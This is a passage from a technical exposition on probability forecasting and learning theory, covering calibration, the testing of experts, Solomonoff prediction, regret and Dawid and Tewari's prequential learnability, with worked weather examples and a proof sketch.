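No formula meets both. Given one that meets the second, we calculate the probability it gives to the first outcome being a 1. If this is above one half, we make the outcome a 0, and otherwise we make it a 1. We then give the formula that outcome and do the same for the next trial. A program can generate the resulting sequence, because a program can calculate the formula, yet the formula never gives the next outcome a probability above one half.

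Someone else could easily learn this sequence, since anyone with the formula can write the program that generates it. Putnam concluded that for every learning machine, another can learn everything the first one can and more. One way to build the better machine is to have it predict the new sequence until a prediction is wrong, then copy the old machine.

Carnap accepted that a formula might not learn some patterns. Putnam had given the example of a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that it was enough to consider laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Putnam thought that scientists could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so an adequate formula should be able to as well.

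Putnam preferred a method that keeps a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and uses the earliest one that still fits the data. This method learns any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg argues that it has no real advantage, because Putnam was comparing a general scheme that leaves the hypotheses open to a fully specified formula. Once someone specifies how the hypotheses arise, the scheme also fails by the same argument.

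### How common is failure?

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares the sequences on which a forecaster fails with those on which it succeeds. In the simplest case, a predictor says 0 or 1 on each trial and succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After its last mistake, the rest of the sequence must match its predictions, so each finite opening leads to only one success. One can number the finite openings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the infinite sequences, so the predictor fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on.

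A weaker standard allows infinitely many mistakes, provided that their share of the predictions tends to zero. A predictor can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these sequences still form a meagre set. Meagreness can be defined by a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, and the second player tries to make the infinite result fall outside a given set. The set is meagre if the second player can always win. Here, on every turn, the second player adds digits that contradict the predictor until half of all its predictions have been wrong, so the share of mistakes does not tend to zero.

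Belot proves similar results for forecasters who issue probabilities, and for contests in which both the forecaster and nature have to be computable.

A meagre set can still have high probability, though. The sequences in which the share of ones tends to one half also form a meagre set, because the second player can keep adding long blocks of ones, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. Belot's results therefore leave open how often a forecaster would meet a bad sequence in practice.

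### Averaging over every program

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff set out to describe an "optimum" learning system of the kind Putnam thought impossible, and in 1970 Leonid Levin made the idea mathematically rigorous. The system is a Bayesian mixture over all the distributions that computer programs can generate, with more weight on those that have shorter programs.

If a distribution has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the distribution gives it. The mixture's total log loss therefore never exceeds the distribution's by more than −log₂ w bits. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which corresponds roughly to a program 100 bits long, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the record. If the outcomes come from a computable distribution, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. This satisfies Putnam's first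 requirement and extends it to patterns that are partly random.

The mixture fails the second requirement because no program can list all the computable distributions. If one could, it could also calculate a mixture of them, and Putnam's argument would produce a computable sequence that the mixture never learns. But the mixture would have to learn that sequence, because it would be on the list.

Levin avoided this problem by including programs that may stop producing output. A program can list these, but it can only approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, finding better and better lower bounds without ever determining how far they are from the true values.

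Sterkenburg concludes that the mixture is not the best of all methods that are computable in this weaker sense. A forecast is a ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities, and rising lower bounds on both do not give a rising lower bound on the ratio. The forecasts are therefore even harder to compute than the joint probabilities, and Putnam's argument applies to them again.

The weights also depend on the programming language. One answer to this problem is that forecasts based on different languages converge as data accumulate. An answer to the worry about computability is to use a computable approximation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that these two answers conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

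### Hiding the forecast

Nature could defeat each of these forecasters because the past determined their exact forecasts. Any forecaster who doesn't randomise does badly on some sequence for the same reason. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every sequence, with probability one over their own random draws.

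In the usual set-up, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe it in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Nature is still an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. Many people found the result hard to believe. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, Foster and Vohra had a technical report ready in 1991, but journal after journal rejected the paper without review, saying the result "cannot be true".

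Hart found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game against nature over a fixed number of days:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew nature's strategy, including any odds nature uses to randomise. The forecaster would then know the chance of rain each day, and could announce the nearest of the ten values 5, 15, 25, …, 95 percent.
2. On days with a 75 percent forecast, the true chance would lie between 70 and 80 percent. Rounding therefore adds at most 5 percentage points of error. Over enough days, chance variation adds at most another 5 on average.
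3. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy nature might use. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the forecaster must then have a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

The theorem makes the last step valid because each side has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. Such a step is not valid in general. As Hart says, every child has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is the mother of all children. Mark Schervish, who also commented on Oakes's proof, offered an intuition for why randomising helps: the more forecasts nature tries to make look bad at once, the easier it is for all of them to look good.

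Hart's proof also shows that an average error of at most 1/N is achievable within N³ days, so 1,000 days are enough for 10 percentage points and a million days for one. After T days, chance variation adds at most ½√(N/T) to the expected error, which is 0.05 for N = 10 and T = 1,000. Rounding adds at most another 0.05, which brings the total to 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but other researchers have constructed explicit ones.

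### Any bet announced in advance

Vovk and Shafer extended the result from calibration to betting tests in general. Each day, a gambler announces how many tickets they would buy at every possible forecast. The forecaster then assigns probabilities to several forecasts, one of which is drawn at random, and nature chooses the weather without seeing the draw.

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains and costs the forecast probability in pounds. A gambler buys one ticket if the forecast is below 50 percent and sells one otherwise. This strategy makes money every time if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent.

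| Forecast | Gambler's bet | Gain if wet | Gain if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Buy one ticket | 51p | −49p |
| 50% | Sell one ticket | −50p | 50p |
| Either, with equal probability | | 0.5p on average | 0.5p on average |

If the forecaster always says 49 percent, nature can make it rain and the gambler wins 51p. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49 and 50 percent, the gambler expects to win only half a penny, whatever the weather. With a choice between 49.9 and 50 percent, the expected win falls to a twentieth of a penny.

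The minimax theorem guarantees a suitable draw against any plan with limited stakes. By using finer divisions each day, the forecaster can make the gambler's total expected winnings arbitrarily small. A gambler who starts with £1 and never risks debt then has only about a 5 percent chance of ever reaching £20, the same protection that correct forecasts would give. The gambler can divide the £1 among many strategies, so the forecaster can face many tests at once. Some of these are stricter than calibration, such as a test of whether the average error shrinks as fast as probability theory requires.

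The forecaster doesn't need to randomise if the gambler's bet varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose the gambler shifts steadily from buying one ticket at 49 percent to selling one at 50 percent. At 49.5 percent the gambler neither buys nor sells, so the forecaster announces 49.5 percent and can't lose. If the gambler would buy at every forecast, the forecaster announces 100 percent, because a ticket that costs £1 can't make a profit. If the gambler would sell at every forecast, the forecaster announces 0 percent.

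Vovk and Shafer suggest that this covers every test anyone could carry out. A bet that jumps at exactly 50 percent requires infinite precision, because a forecast may be closer to 50 percent than any instrument or program can detect. The result changes the answer to Dawid's original question. If the gambler's whole strategy is known beforehand, the forecaster follows a fixed rule, and that rule defines a joint distribution that passes the given test on every sequence. It is strange to call this distribution a belief, though, because it comes entirely from the gambler's plans and contains no information about the weather.

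### What does passing a test prove?

These results help someone who only wants calibrated forecasts, but they make it harder for a tester to find out whether a forecaster understands the weather. Vovk and Shafer doubted whether the numbers should be called predictions, and suggested "descriptions of the past" instead. They also concluded that it means very little to say a sequence follows some completely unknown probability distribution.

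The problem extends far beyond calibration. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass any fixed-length test that uses only the record and that a true expert is likely to pass.

Foster and Vohra (2011) explain why in *Calibration*. If nature chooses a distribution at random, the average of the possible distributions, weighted by their odds, is itself a distribution. A forecaster who knew those odds could forecast from this average and would then be a true expert. If the test passes true experts at least 95 percent of the time, this forecaster would pass too. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to any strategy nature might use, and the minimax theorem again implies that one strategy works against all of them, without any knowledge of which one nature is using.

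The simplest case is a test with a single trial. If the test fails at most 5 percent of true experts, it can't fail a forecast of 50 percent, whatever the outcome, so anyone can pass by forecasting 50 percent.

Olszewski and Sandroni give the example of a tester, Alice, who wants to hire an expert, Bob. Suppose she offers him £100 for his theory, with a £1,000 penalty if her test rejects it, and the test rejects true experts 5 percent of the time. A true expert expects to gain at least £50. But if Bob can pass the test 95 percent of the time on every sequence without knowing anything about the data, he also expects at least £50, even if he assumes the worst about the data, so the contract attracts uninformed forecasters as well as true experts.

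If nobody can manipulate the test, some sequence would leave an ignorant Bob £900 worse off. This deters him if he judges the contract by its worst case, but he might still sign if he is more optimistic. Olszewski and Sandroni's own non-manipulable test, which examines forecasts that were never issued, guarantees only that he fails on some sequences. For any finite list of distributions, he can still randomise so that he is likely to pass under every one of them.

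### Catching an ignorant forecaster

Alice has a better chance if she can compare Bob with another forecaster. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks frequencies on days grouped by both forecasters' predictions, such as the days when Ann says 70 percent and Ben says 40. If there are enough such days, at least one of them fails, as in Dawid's argument that calibrated forecasters must agree.

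A true expert passes this test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. When a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster has a chance of passing only for a meagre set of data-generating mechanisms. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test for two experts, one of them informed, has a similar limit. Either it identifies the informed expert, or the other expert's forecasts were close to the informed one's, so failing to tell them apart hardly matters for the forecasts already made. Comparing forecasters can't reveal that all of them are ignorant.

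Alice can also use what she knows about the source of the data. If she knows that the trials are independent with a constant chance of a 1, Sandroni and Shmaya let her require the same forecast every time, equal to the long-run frequency. A finite version of this test could allow an error of one percentage point over 10,000 trials. Someone who knows the chance would then pass at least 95 percent of the time, while someone who picks a number at random between 0 and 100 percent would pass about 2 percent of the time.

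The minimax argument fails here because it relies on mixtures. If nature picks one of two coins at random, the correct forecasts change as the tosses reveal which coin it is, so the mixture isn't a coin with one constant chance. If Alice assumes only that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, she allows mixtures too, and Bob can again fool any finite test. Sandroni and Shmaya therefore needed an infinite record for that case.

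Keeping the test secret may not stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. Foster and Vohra note that a secret test is in effect a random choice among known tests. If each of those is likely to pass true experts, so is the random choice, and an ignorant forecaster can prepare for it. In an example from Olszewski and Sandroni, the test Alice chooses almost always has some sequences on which Bob is certain to fail, but for any particular sequence, she is unlikely to choose a test that rejects him. He would fail reliably only if the sequence depended on which test she had picked.

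But Bob needs to know how Alice makes her choice. Olszewski and Sandroni note that no strategy passes every possible test, so Bob may still fail a test he can't anticipate. They also mention a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to fool. The minimax theorem guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but Bob still has to find it and carry it out.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass mark with a contract whose payment depends on the outcomes, and looks at whether a forecaster will accept it. The chance to acquire information raises an expert's expected payoff exactly when the expert would be most reluctant to sign. This makes it possible to design a contract that experts accept and charlatans refuse.

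### Choosing the competition

Laplace's rule would fail Alice's test for constant forecasts on the second trial, because the rule changes its forecast after every outcome. The test is fair to someone who claims to know the chance already, but wrong for a system meant to learn it. Such a system starts without knowing the chance, so one can instead ask how much worse it does than forecasters who knew the chance from the start.

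By this standard, a forecaster can have a guarantee for every sequence without randomising. For any 100 outcomes, the total log loss of Laplace's rule exceeds that of the best constant forecast by at most ln 101, or 4.6 nats. Learning theorists call this difference regret. Even on the alternating sequence chosen to defeat it, the rule loses 71.4 nats and the best constant forecast loses 69.3, so the regret is only 2.1. A rival that forecast the alternation with certainty would have zero loss, 71.4 nats less than the rule, so the guarantee is meaningful only for a stated class of rivals.

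## What does it mean for a class of predictors to be prequentially learnable?

The guarantee for Laplace's rule is relative to the constant forecasts. Learning theorists compare a learner with much richer sets of predictors. Dawid and Tewari used such sets to define what it means to learn from data that may come from any process.

Each trial now has an input x and an outcome y. For a rain forecaster, x might be the morning's barometer reading and y whether it rains that day. A predictor is a function f that gives a prediction for every possible input. For example, f might predict rain whenever the pressure is below 1,000 millibars. A function class F is a set of predictors, such as the rules of this form with every possible cut-off. The learner chooses predictors from F and tries to predict as well as the best one in it.

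In Dawid and Tewari's main case, the prediction is one of two labels, such as wet or dry, with no probability attached. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Dawid and Tewari also cover numerical predictions, using absolute error as the loss.

Here z is the pair (x, y), and ℓ(z, f) is the loss of f on z. If z comes from a distribution D, the expected loss of f is ℓ(D, f), which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) call the risk of f in *Statistical Learning Theory*. If the chance of rain is 70 percent, a predictor that always predicts rain has a risk of 0.3.

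Most of the examples below use a class of two predictors, "always wet" and "always dry", which ignore the input. From here on, regret means average regret per trial. Under each of the four definitions, F is learnable if some learner's worst-case expected regret tends to zero as the number of trials n grows.

### Independent draws

In the classical theory, n pairs come independently from one unknown distribution D. The learner sees all of them and then chooses a single function f̂ₙ from F. The learner pays the expected loss of f̂ₙ on a fresh draw from D, and the rival is the best function in F for that D. The worst case is over all distributions D:

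sup_D E[ ℓ(D, f̂ₙ) − inf_f ℓ(D, f) ]

Here "sup" means the largest value and "inf" the smallest, or the limit the values approach if none of them reaches it. E is the average over the samples the learner might have seen.

The usual learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the function with the smallest average loss on the data. With the two constant predictors, ERM predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far. Suppose the chance of rain is 54 percent, so "always dry" has an expected loss 0.08 higher than "always wet". After 100 days, ERM chooses "always dry" about 21 percent of the time, so its expected regret is about 0.017. This is close to the worst case, because ERM would almost never choose wrongly if the chance of rain were 90 percent, and a wrong choice would add little loss if it were 51 percent. The worst-case expected regret shrinks in proportion to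 1/√n as the number of days n grows, so this class is learnable.

### Arbitrary sequences

Online learning theory makes no assumption about where the data come from. As Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), risk is then undefined because there is no distribution to average over. The learner incurs losses on the data that actually occur.

Before trial t, the learner chooses a function f̂ₜ₋₁ using only the first t − 1 pairs. The pair zₜ then appears. The rival is the one function in F with the smallest total loss on the whole sequence, and the worst case is over all sequences z₁, …, zₙ:

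sup_z E[ (1/n) Σ ℓ(zₜ, f̂ₜ₋₁) − inf_f (1/n) Σ ℓ(zₜ, f) ]

The expectation now covers only the learner's own random choices. A learner who doesn't randomize does badly, because nature can make every prediction wrong, as in Putnam's argument against Carnap. One of the two constant predictors is wrong on at most half the days, so the regret is at least 0.5 however long the sequence is.

Suppose there will be 100 days. Before each day, a better learner tosses a fair coin for every day after it, combines these imaginary days with the real days so far, and predicts the majority outcome of these 99 days. This learner's expected regret is 0.04 on every possible sequence. No learner can guarantee less, because if a fair coin decides the weather, any learner is wrong on 50 days on average, while the better of the two constants, chosen in hindsight, is wrong on about 46.

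Nature may also respond to the learner's earlier random choices. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) proves that the worst case is then no worse than for fixed sequences, as long as nature can't see the current random choice.

The rival has to be a fixed function, because one that could switch between "always wet" and "always dry" each day would never be wrong, and the learner's regret on fair-coin weather would be 0.5. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) makes the same point about a more complicated problem, in which total regret against an unrestricted sequence of functions always grows in proportion to the number of trials.

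### One final function for a whole process

Dawid and Tewari's definitions keep the expected losses of the classical theory but drop the assumption of independent draws. The n pairs can have any joint distribution P, so the chance of rain, for example, can drift or depend on the past week's weather. The conditional law Pₜ is the distribution of the t-th pair given everything observed before it, so ℓ(Pₜ, f) is the expected loss of f on trial t given that past.

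For process learnability, the learner sees the entire sequence and then chooses one function f̂ₙ. The learner pays that function's average expected loss over all the conditional laws along the path, and the rival is the fixed function with the smallest such average:

sup_P E[ (1/n) Σ ℓ(Pₜ, f̂ₙ) − inf_f (1/n) Σ ℓ(Pₜ, f) ]

If the draws are independent and come from a single D, every Pₜ equals D and the expression reduces to the classical one.

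The final function is evaluated on trials whose outcomes helped to choose it. It must still do well on average over the outcomes each of those trials might have had, so fitting the observed outcomes isn't enough. But a forecaster who issues predictions one at a time never has this hindsight.

### The prequential definition

The prequential version combines the conditional laws with the rule against looking ahead. As in online learning, the learner chooses f̂ₜ₋₁ from the first t − 1 pairs, and f̂₀ before any data arrive. The learner then pays ℓ(Pₜ, f̂ₜ₋₁), the expected loss of that function on the next pair. The rival is the best fixed function on the same path, measured by the same conditional laws. In full, the quantity is

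Vₙ(F) = inf_f̂ sup_P E[ (1/n) Σ ℓ(Pₜ, f̂ₜ₋₁) − inf_f (1/n) Σ ℓ(Pₜ, f) ]

where the sums run over t = 1, …, n. The first infimum is over all the learner's possible strategies f̂₀, …, f̂ₙ₋₁, and the supremum is over all joint distributions for the n pairs. E averages over the paths that P can produce and over the learner's random choices. The class F is prequentially learnable if Vₙ(F) tends to zero.

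The infimum comes before the supremum, so one strategy has to work for every P. The learner may know n, as the coin-tossing learner did, but not P.

The Markov chain from the calibration section shows how the payments work. The chance of rain on the first day is its long-run value of 75 percent. After that, it is 90 percent following a wet day and 30 percent following a dry one. The learner starts with "always wet" and then chooses the constant predictor that matches the previous day's weather.

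| Day | Weather | Chance of rain under Pₜ | Learner's prediction | Expected loss: learner | Expected loss: always wet | Actual loss: learner | Actual loss: always wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 0.75 | Wet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wet | 0.90 | Wet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Dry | 0.90 | Wet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Wet | 0.30 | Dry | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.75 | 1.15 | 2 | 1 |

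"Always dry" does worse than "always wet" by both measures, so the rival is "always wet". Averaged over four days, the learner's regret under the conditional laws is (0.75 − 1.15)/4 = −0.10. It is negative because the learner may change functions, while the rival must keep the same one. The online regret for the same four days is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. Predicting dry on day 4 was the right decision given the chances, but it rained.

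Over a long run of this chain, the learner's average expected loss is 0.15 and the rival's is 0.25. Beating the rival on this chain isn't enough to meet Dawid and Tewari's standard, because P might be a different distribution. If wet and dry days alternate, copying yesterday's weather is wrong every day after the first, and the regret approaches 0.5.

Some processes, such as alternating weather, have only one possible path. When P gives probability one to a single sequence z₁, …, zₙ, each conditional law Pₜ gives probability one to zₜ. The expected loss ℓ(Pₜ, f) then equals the actual loss ℓ(zₜ, f), and the regret becomes the online regret on that sequence. The supremum over all P includes these processes, so Vₙ(F) is at least the corresponding online value.

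Fixed sequences also show most clearly how prequential learnability differs from process learnability. Suppose P gives 60 wet days followed by 40 dry ones with certainty. The process learner sees all 100 days before choosing, picks "always wet" and has zero regret. ERM does equally well on every fixed sequence, because its final function is by definition the best one in hindsight. The prequential learner has to choose before each day and doesn't know that the weather will change on day 61. (For binary prediction the same classes are nevertheless learnable under both definitions.)

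| Definition | When the learner chooses | What the learner pays | Rival | Worst case over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Once, after all n pairs | Expected loss under D | Best function for D | All distributions D |
| Online | Before each pair | Actual losses | Best fixed function for the actual losses | All sequences |
| Process | Once, after all n pairs | Average expected loss under P₁, …, Pₙ | Best fixed function for the same average | All joint distributions P |
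| Prequential | Before each pair | Average expected loss under P₁, …, Pₙ | Best fixed function for the same average | All joint distributions P |

Other researchers have studied smaller sets of processes. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) limits the distributions from which nature may draw the inputs, with limits ranging from a single known set-up to a completely free adversary. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) belongs to a line of work in which researchers ask, in part, which processes allow learning, instead of requiring success on all of them.

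### A coin chooses the source for good

Dawid and Tewari use a mixture of two sources to show why the rival should depend on the path. A single coin toss decides whether all the data come from a coastal weather station or a mountain one. It rains on 80 percent of days at the coast and 30 percent in the mountains, independently from day to day. Each day's input includes the station's name.

Before the first day, the chance of rain is 55 percent. The first input reveals the station, and from day 2 on, Pₜ is the coastal distribution on half of the possible paths and the mountain distribution on the other half. The best fixed function in our small class is "always wet" on a coastal path, with an expected loss of 0.2 a day, and "always dry" on a mountain path, with an expected loss of 0.3 a day. Even with an infinite record, the best function is random because it depends on how the coin fell.

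The definition allows for this because the infimum over f is inside the expectation. The rival is chosen after the path is known, so its loss averages (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. If the infimum were outside, the rival would be the single function with the lowest expected loss over both stations, which is "always wet" with 0.45. A learner that always predicted rain would then have no regret, even though it would be wrong on 70 percent of days in the mountains.

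A learner can meet the stricter standard here without knowing anything about stations, just by predicting whichever outcome has been more common so far. After 31 days in the mountains, wet days outnumber dry ones only about 1 percent of the time.

If the inputs did not name the station, Pₜ would approach one of the two distributions gradually. After two wet days, the probability that the station is the coastal one is 0.88, and the chance of rain on the third day is 74 percent. The best function would still settle on one of the same two answers. There can also be infinitely many sources. In another of Dawid and Tewari's examples, all the outcomes share one random error, as with the readings from the faulty scale, and the best function is the true function shifted by that error.

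Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, had already argued that a learner should care about the future of the sequence at hand, not about "inaccessible alternative dynamical systems". Their simplest example is a mixture that produces all zeros or all ones with equal probability. They compared the learner's average losses with the long-run averages under whichever source was chosen, and proved that, by this standard, learning a mixture needs no more data than learning its components.

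Shalizi and Kontorovich also criticized the conditional law as a target. *Predictive PAC learnability* (2010), by Vladimir Pestov, had proposed judging a function by its expected loss on the next trial, given the data so far. They objected that this leaves the learner with "a perpetually moving target". In the Markov chain, for example, the better constant for tomorrow changes whenever the weather does. Dawid and Tewari's definitions also use the conditional laws but average over all of them, and in the chain this average has a stable best function. In a mixture of independent sources the two approaches agree, since the average of the conditional laws converges to the chosen source.

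### Why nobody can compute this regret from a record

We computed the expected losses in the table using probabilities we had assumed for the chain. A forecaster who has seen only wet, wet, dry, wet doesn't know those probabilities. The same four days might have come from a process certain to produce exactly that sequence. The learner's regret would then be 0.25 instead of −0.10, even though the predictions and outcomes are the same.

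Grading a forecaster by this regret would therefore break the weak prequential principle. Online regret uses only the chosen functions and the observed pairs, and Dawid and Tewari say that it obeys the principle, because each function is tested on an observation that played no part in choosing it. Their prequential definition keeps that separation between learning and evaluation, but it describes how hard a learning problem is and isn't meant for grading a forecaster's record. Vₙ(F) is a property of the class and the loss function, not of any particular learner or dataset.

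Taking the supremum over all P differs from applying the strong principle because the learner does not have access to nature's joint distribution. Under the strong principle, the forecaster and nature share that distribution.

The risk in the classical theory is also unobservable, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress, but an analyst can estimate it from a fresh sample because every draw comes from the same D. A general process, by contrast, gives only one draw from each Pₜ.

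The learner's actual average loss on a record is still a good estimate of its average loss under the conditional laws, because the differences between its actual and expected losses average out, like the forecast errors in the calibration theorem. After 10,000 trials, the standard deviation of the average difference is at most 0.005. The same is true for any one function picked in advance.

The trouble comes from choosing the rival in hindsight. On fair-coin weather, both constants have an expected loss of 0.5 every day, so every learner's regret under the conditional laws is zero. The online regret averages 0.04 over 100 days, all of it due to the luck of whichever constant did better. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) show in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* that, under fairly broad conditions, the best guarantee for online regret equals a gap of this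 kind for the least favourable joint distribution. The gap is between the lowest expected loss a player could achieve by choosing afresh on each trial, knowing Pₜ, and the lowest actual loss of a fixed function.

With two constant predictors, the effect of luck shrinks as n grows, but with a larger class it may not. Suppose the input is the date and F contains a predictor for every possible list of wet dates. For any record of the weather, one of these predictors matches it perfectly. If each day's weather is a fair coin flip, that predictor has an actual loss of zero and an expected loss of 0.5, however long the record. How far online regret can replace unobservable regret therefore depends on the size of the class.

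### No regret and poor predictions

A learner can have zero regret without knowing much about the data-generating mechanism. If days are independent, a learner choosing between "always wet" and "always dry" only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above or below 50 percent. It would choose "always wet" whether the chance was 60 or 90 percent.

The learner also doesn't have to be calibrated. If it rains on 60 percent of days, independently, "always wet" is the better of the two constant predictors, and a learner who sticks to it has no regret. But if its predictions are read as 100 percent forecasts of rain, they are 40 percentage points too high. A different loss and a class of probability forecasts would bring low regret closer to calibration, but regret would still compare total losses and not check the forecasts on selected days.

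A learner can also have low regret and still have a large loss. On alternating weather, both constant predictors are wrong half the time, so a learner that is also wrong half the time has no regret, even though the pattern is simple. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split a learned function's excess loss over the best conceivable function into two parts. The estimation error is the gap between the learned function and the best one in the class, and it is the only part that regret covers. The approximation error is the gap between the best function in the class and the best conceivable one.

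A richer class can reduce the second. Suppose each day's input is yesterday's weather, and F contains all four functions from that input to a prediction. One predicts the opposite of yesterday's weather, and is always right when the weather alternates. Another predicts the same weather as yesterday. In the Markov chain, its long-run expected loss is 0.15, the lowest possible, compared with 0.25 for "always wet". The four functions are still easy to learn, but the learner can't keep enlarging the class indefinitely, because the class would eventually include something like the predictor for every list of dates.

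The definition also assumes that the learner's choices can't affect what happens next, because the joint distribution P covers only the observations. This is reasonable for rain but not always for traffic, since drivers may stay away from a road where a jam is predicted. Ordinary regret still scores a rival on the traffic that followed the learner's predictions, even if the rival's predictions would have led to different traffic. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in such cases, since a learner can lower it by steering towards situations in which the rivals look bad. The paper proposes comparing the learner with what would have happened if the rival had made all the choices from the start. It also proves that a learner who sees only the losses of their own choices can't guarantee that this kind of regret, averaged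 over trials, will vanish, unless there is a limit on how far back the environment's memory goes.

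## Which classes are prequentially learnable?

Dawid and Tewari proved that, with a loss of 1 for each error, a class of binary predictors is prequentially learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. They also proved that the same condition determines process learnability, and learning theorists already knew that it determines online learnability. The same classes are therefore learnable whether we judge a learner by the conditional laws of an arbitrary process or by its losses on an arbitrary sequence.

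The condition excludes some very simple classes. One is the class of rules that predict rain whenever the pressure is below some cut-off, where the cut-off may be any real number. A forecaster can learn a good cut-off from independent draws, but the class is not prequentially learnable.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The classical theory measures a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

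- "Always wet" and "always dry" can give one input either label, but they give any two inputs the same label. The VC dimension is 1.
- The four functions from yesterday's weather to a prediction can label the inputs "wet yesterday" and "dry yesterday" in all four ways. The VC dimension is 2.
- A class with a predictor for every list of wet dates can label any number of dates in every way. The VC dimension is infinite.

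With independent draws, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM then learns it.

The Littlestone dimension allows each input to depend on the labels of the earlier ones. The possible sequences of inputs form a binary tree. Each node holds an input and has two branches, one for each possible label, that lead to the next input. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some predictor in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest tree that the class shatters.

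If a class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, those inputs also give a shattered tree, with the same input at every node on a level. The VC dimension is therefore never larger than the Littlestone dimension, as *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. A shattered tree of depth d has 2ᵈ paths, and the class must contain a different predictor for each, so the Littlestone dimension of a class with N predictors is at most log₂ N. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) also states this standard fact.

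To see how the two dimensions differ, suppose the pressure has seven possible values, numbered 1 to 7, and the class contains the eight different rules that predict rain below a cut-off. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule predicts rain at a higher pressure and dry weather at a lower one. But a questioner can start with 4, then ask about 2 or 6, and finish with 1, 3, 5 or 7, depending on the answers. Each of the eight possible sequences of answers fits one of the rules, so the Littlestone dimension is 3.

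Littlestone showed in 1988 that if some predictor in the class fits every label, a learner who doesn't randomise can guarantee at most d mistakes, and no fewer, where d is the dimension of the class. His learner discards each predictor that has made an error and divides the rest into those that predict "wet" for the new input and those that predict "dry". It then predicts the label whose group has the higher Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the predictors they came from, because joining their shattered trees under the new input would make a deeper shattered tree. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the learner makes at most d mistakes. A questioner who always reveals the label the learner did not predict can force d mistakes from any learner who doesn't randomise.

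In 2009, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz extended the result to data that no predictor in the class fits perfectly. The learner then has to randomise, and its average regret tends to zero exactly when the class's Littlestone dimension is finite.

### How well a class can match coin flips

Dawid and Tewari's proof uses a third measure, the sequential Rademacher complexity. Write +1 for wet and −1 for dry, and let ε₁, …, εₙ be fair coin flips with the same two values. In a tree of inputs, the flips determine a path, and xₜ(ε₁, …, εₜ₋₁) is the input that the path reaches on level t. The complexity is

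Rₙ(F) = sup_x E[ sup_f (1/n) Σ εₜ f(xₜ(ε₁, …, εₜ₋₁)) ]

where the outer supremum is over all trees of depth n and E averages over the flips. The sum counts the flips that f matches minus those it misses. Rₙ(F) therefore measures how well the best predictor, chosen afterwards, can appear to have predicted pure noise.

With the two constant predictors and 100 flips, the better one matches about 54 flips and misses about 46, so R₁₀₀(F) is about (54 − 46)/100 = 0.08. Rₙ(F) tends to zero for any class with finite Littlestone dimension. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension shatters a tree of every depth, so some predictor in the class matches all the flips and Rₙ(F) is 1 for every n.

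### The proof

One half of the equivalence follows from the previous section. A process may produce one fixed sequence with certainty, so Vₙ(F) is at least the online value, and a class that isn't learnable online isn't prequentially learnable either.

For the other half, take any process and any learner. Adding and subtracting the actual losses splits the prequential regret into three parts:

- Learner's luck: (1/n) Σ [ℓ(Pₜ, f̂ₜ₋₁) − ℓ(zₜ, f̂ₜ₋₁)]
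- Online regret: (1/n) Σ ℓ(zₜ, f̂ₜ₋₁) − inf_f (1/n) Σ ℓ(zₜ, f)
- Rival's luck: inf_f (1/n) Σ ℓ(zₜ, f) − inf_f (1/n) Σ ℓ(Pₜ, f)

In the four-day Markov chain example from the previous section, the learner had an expected loss of 0.75 and an actual loss of 2. The rival, "always wet", had an expected loss of 1.15 and an actual loss of 1.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's luck | (0.75 − 2)/4 | −0.3125 |
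| Online regret | (2 − 1)/4 | 0.25 |
| Rival's luck | (1 − 1.15)/4 | −0.0375 |
| Prequential regret | (0.75 − 1.15)/4 | −0.10 |

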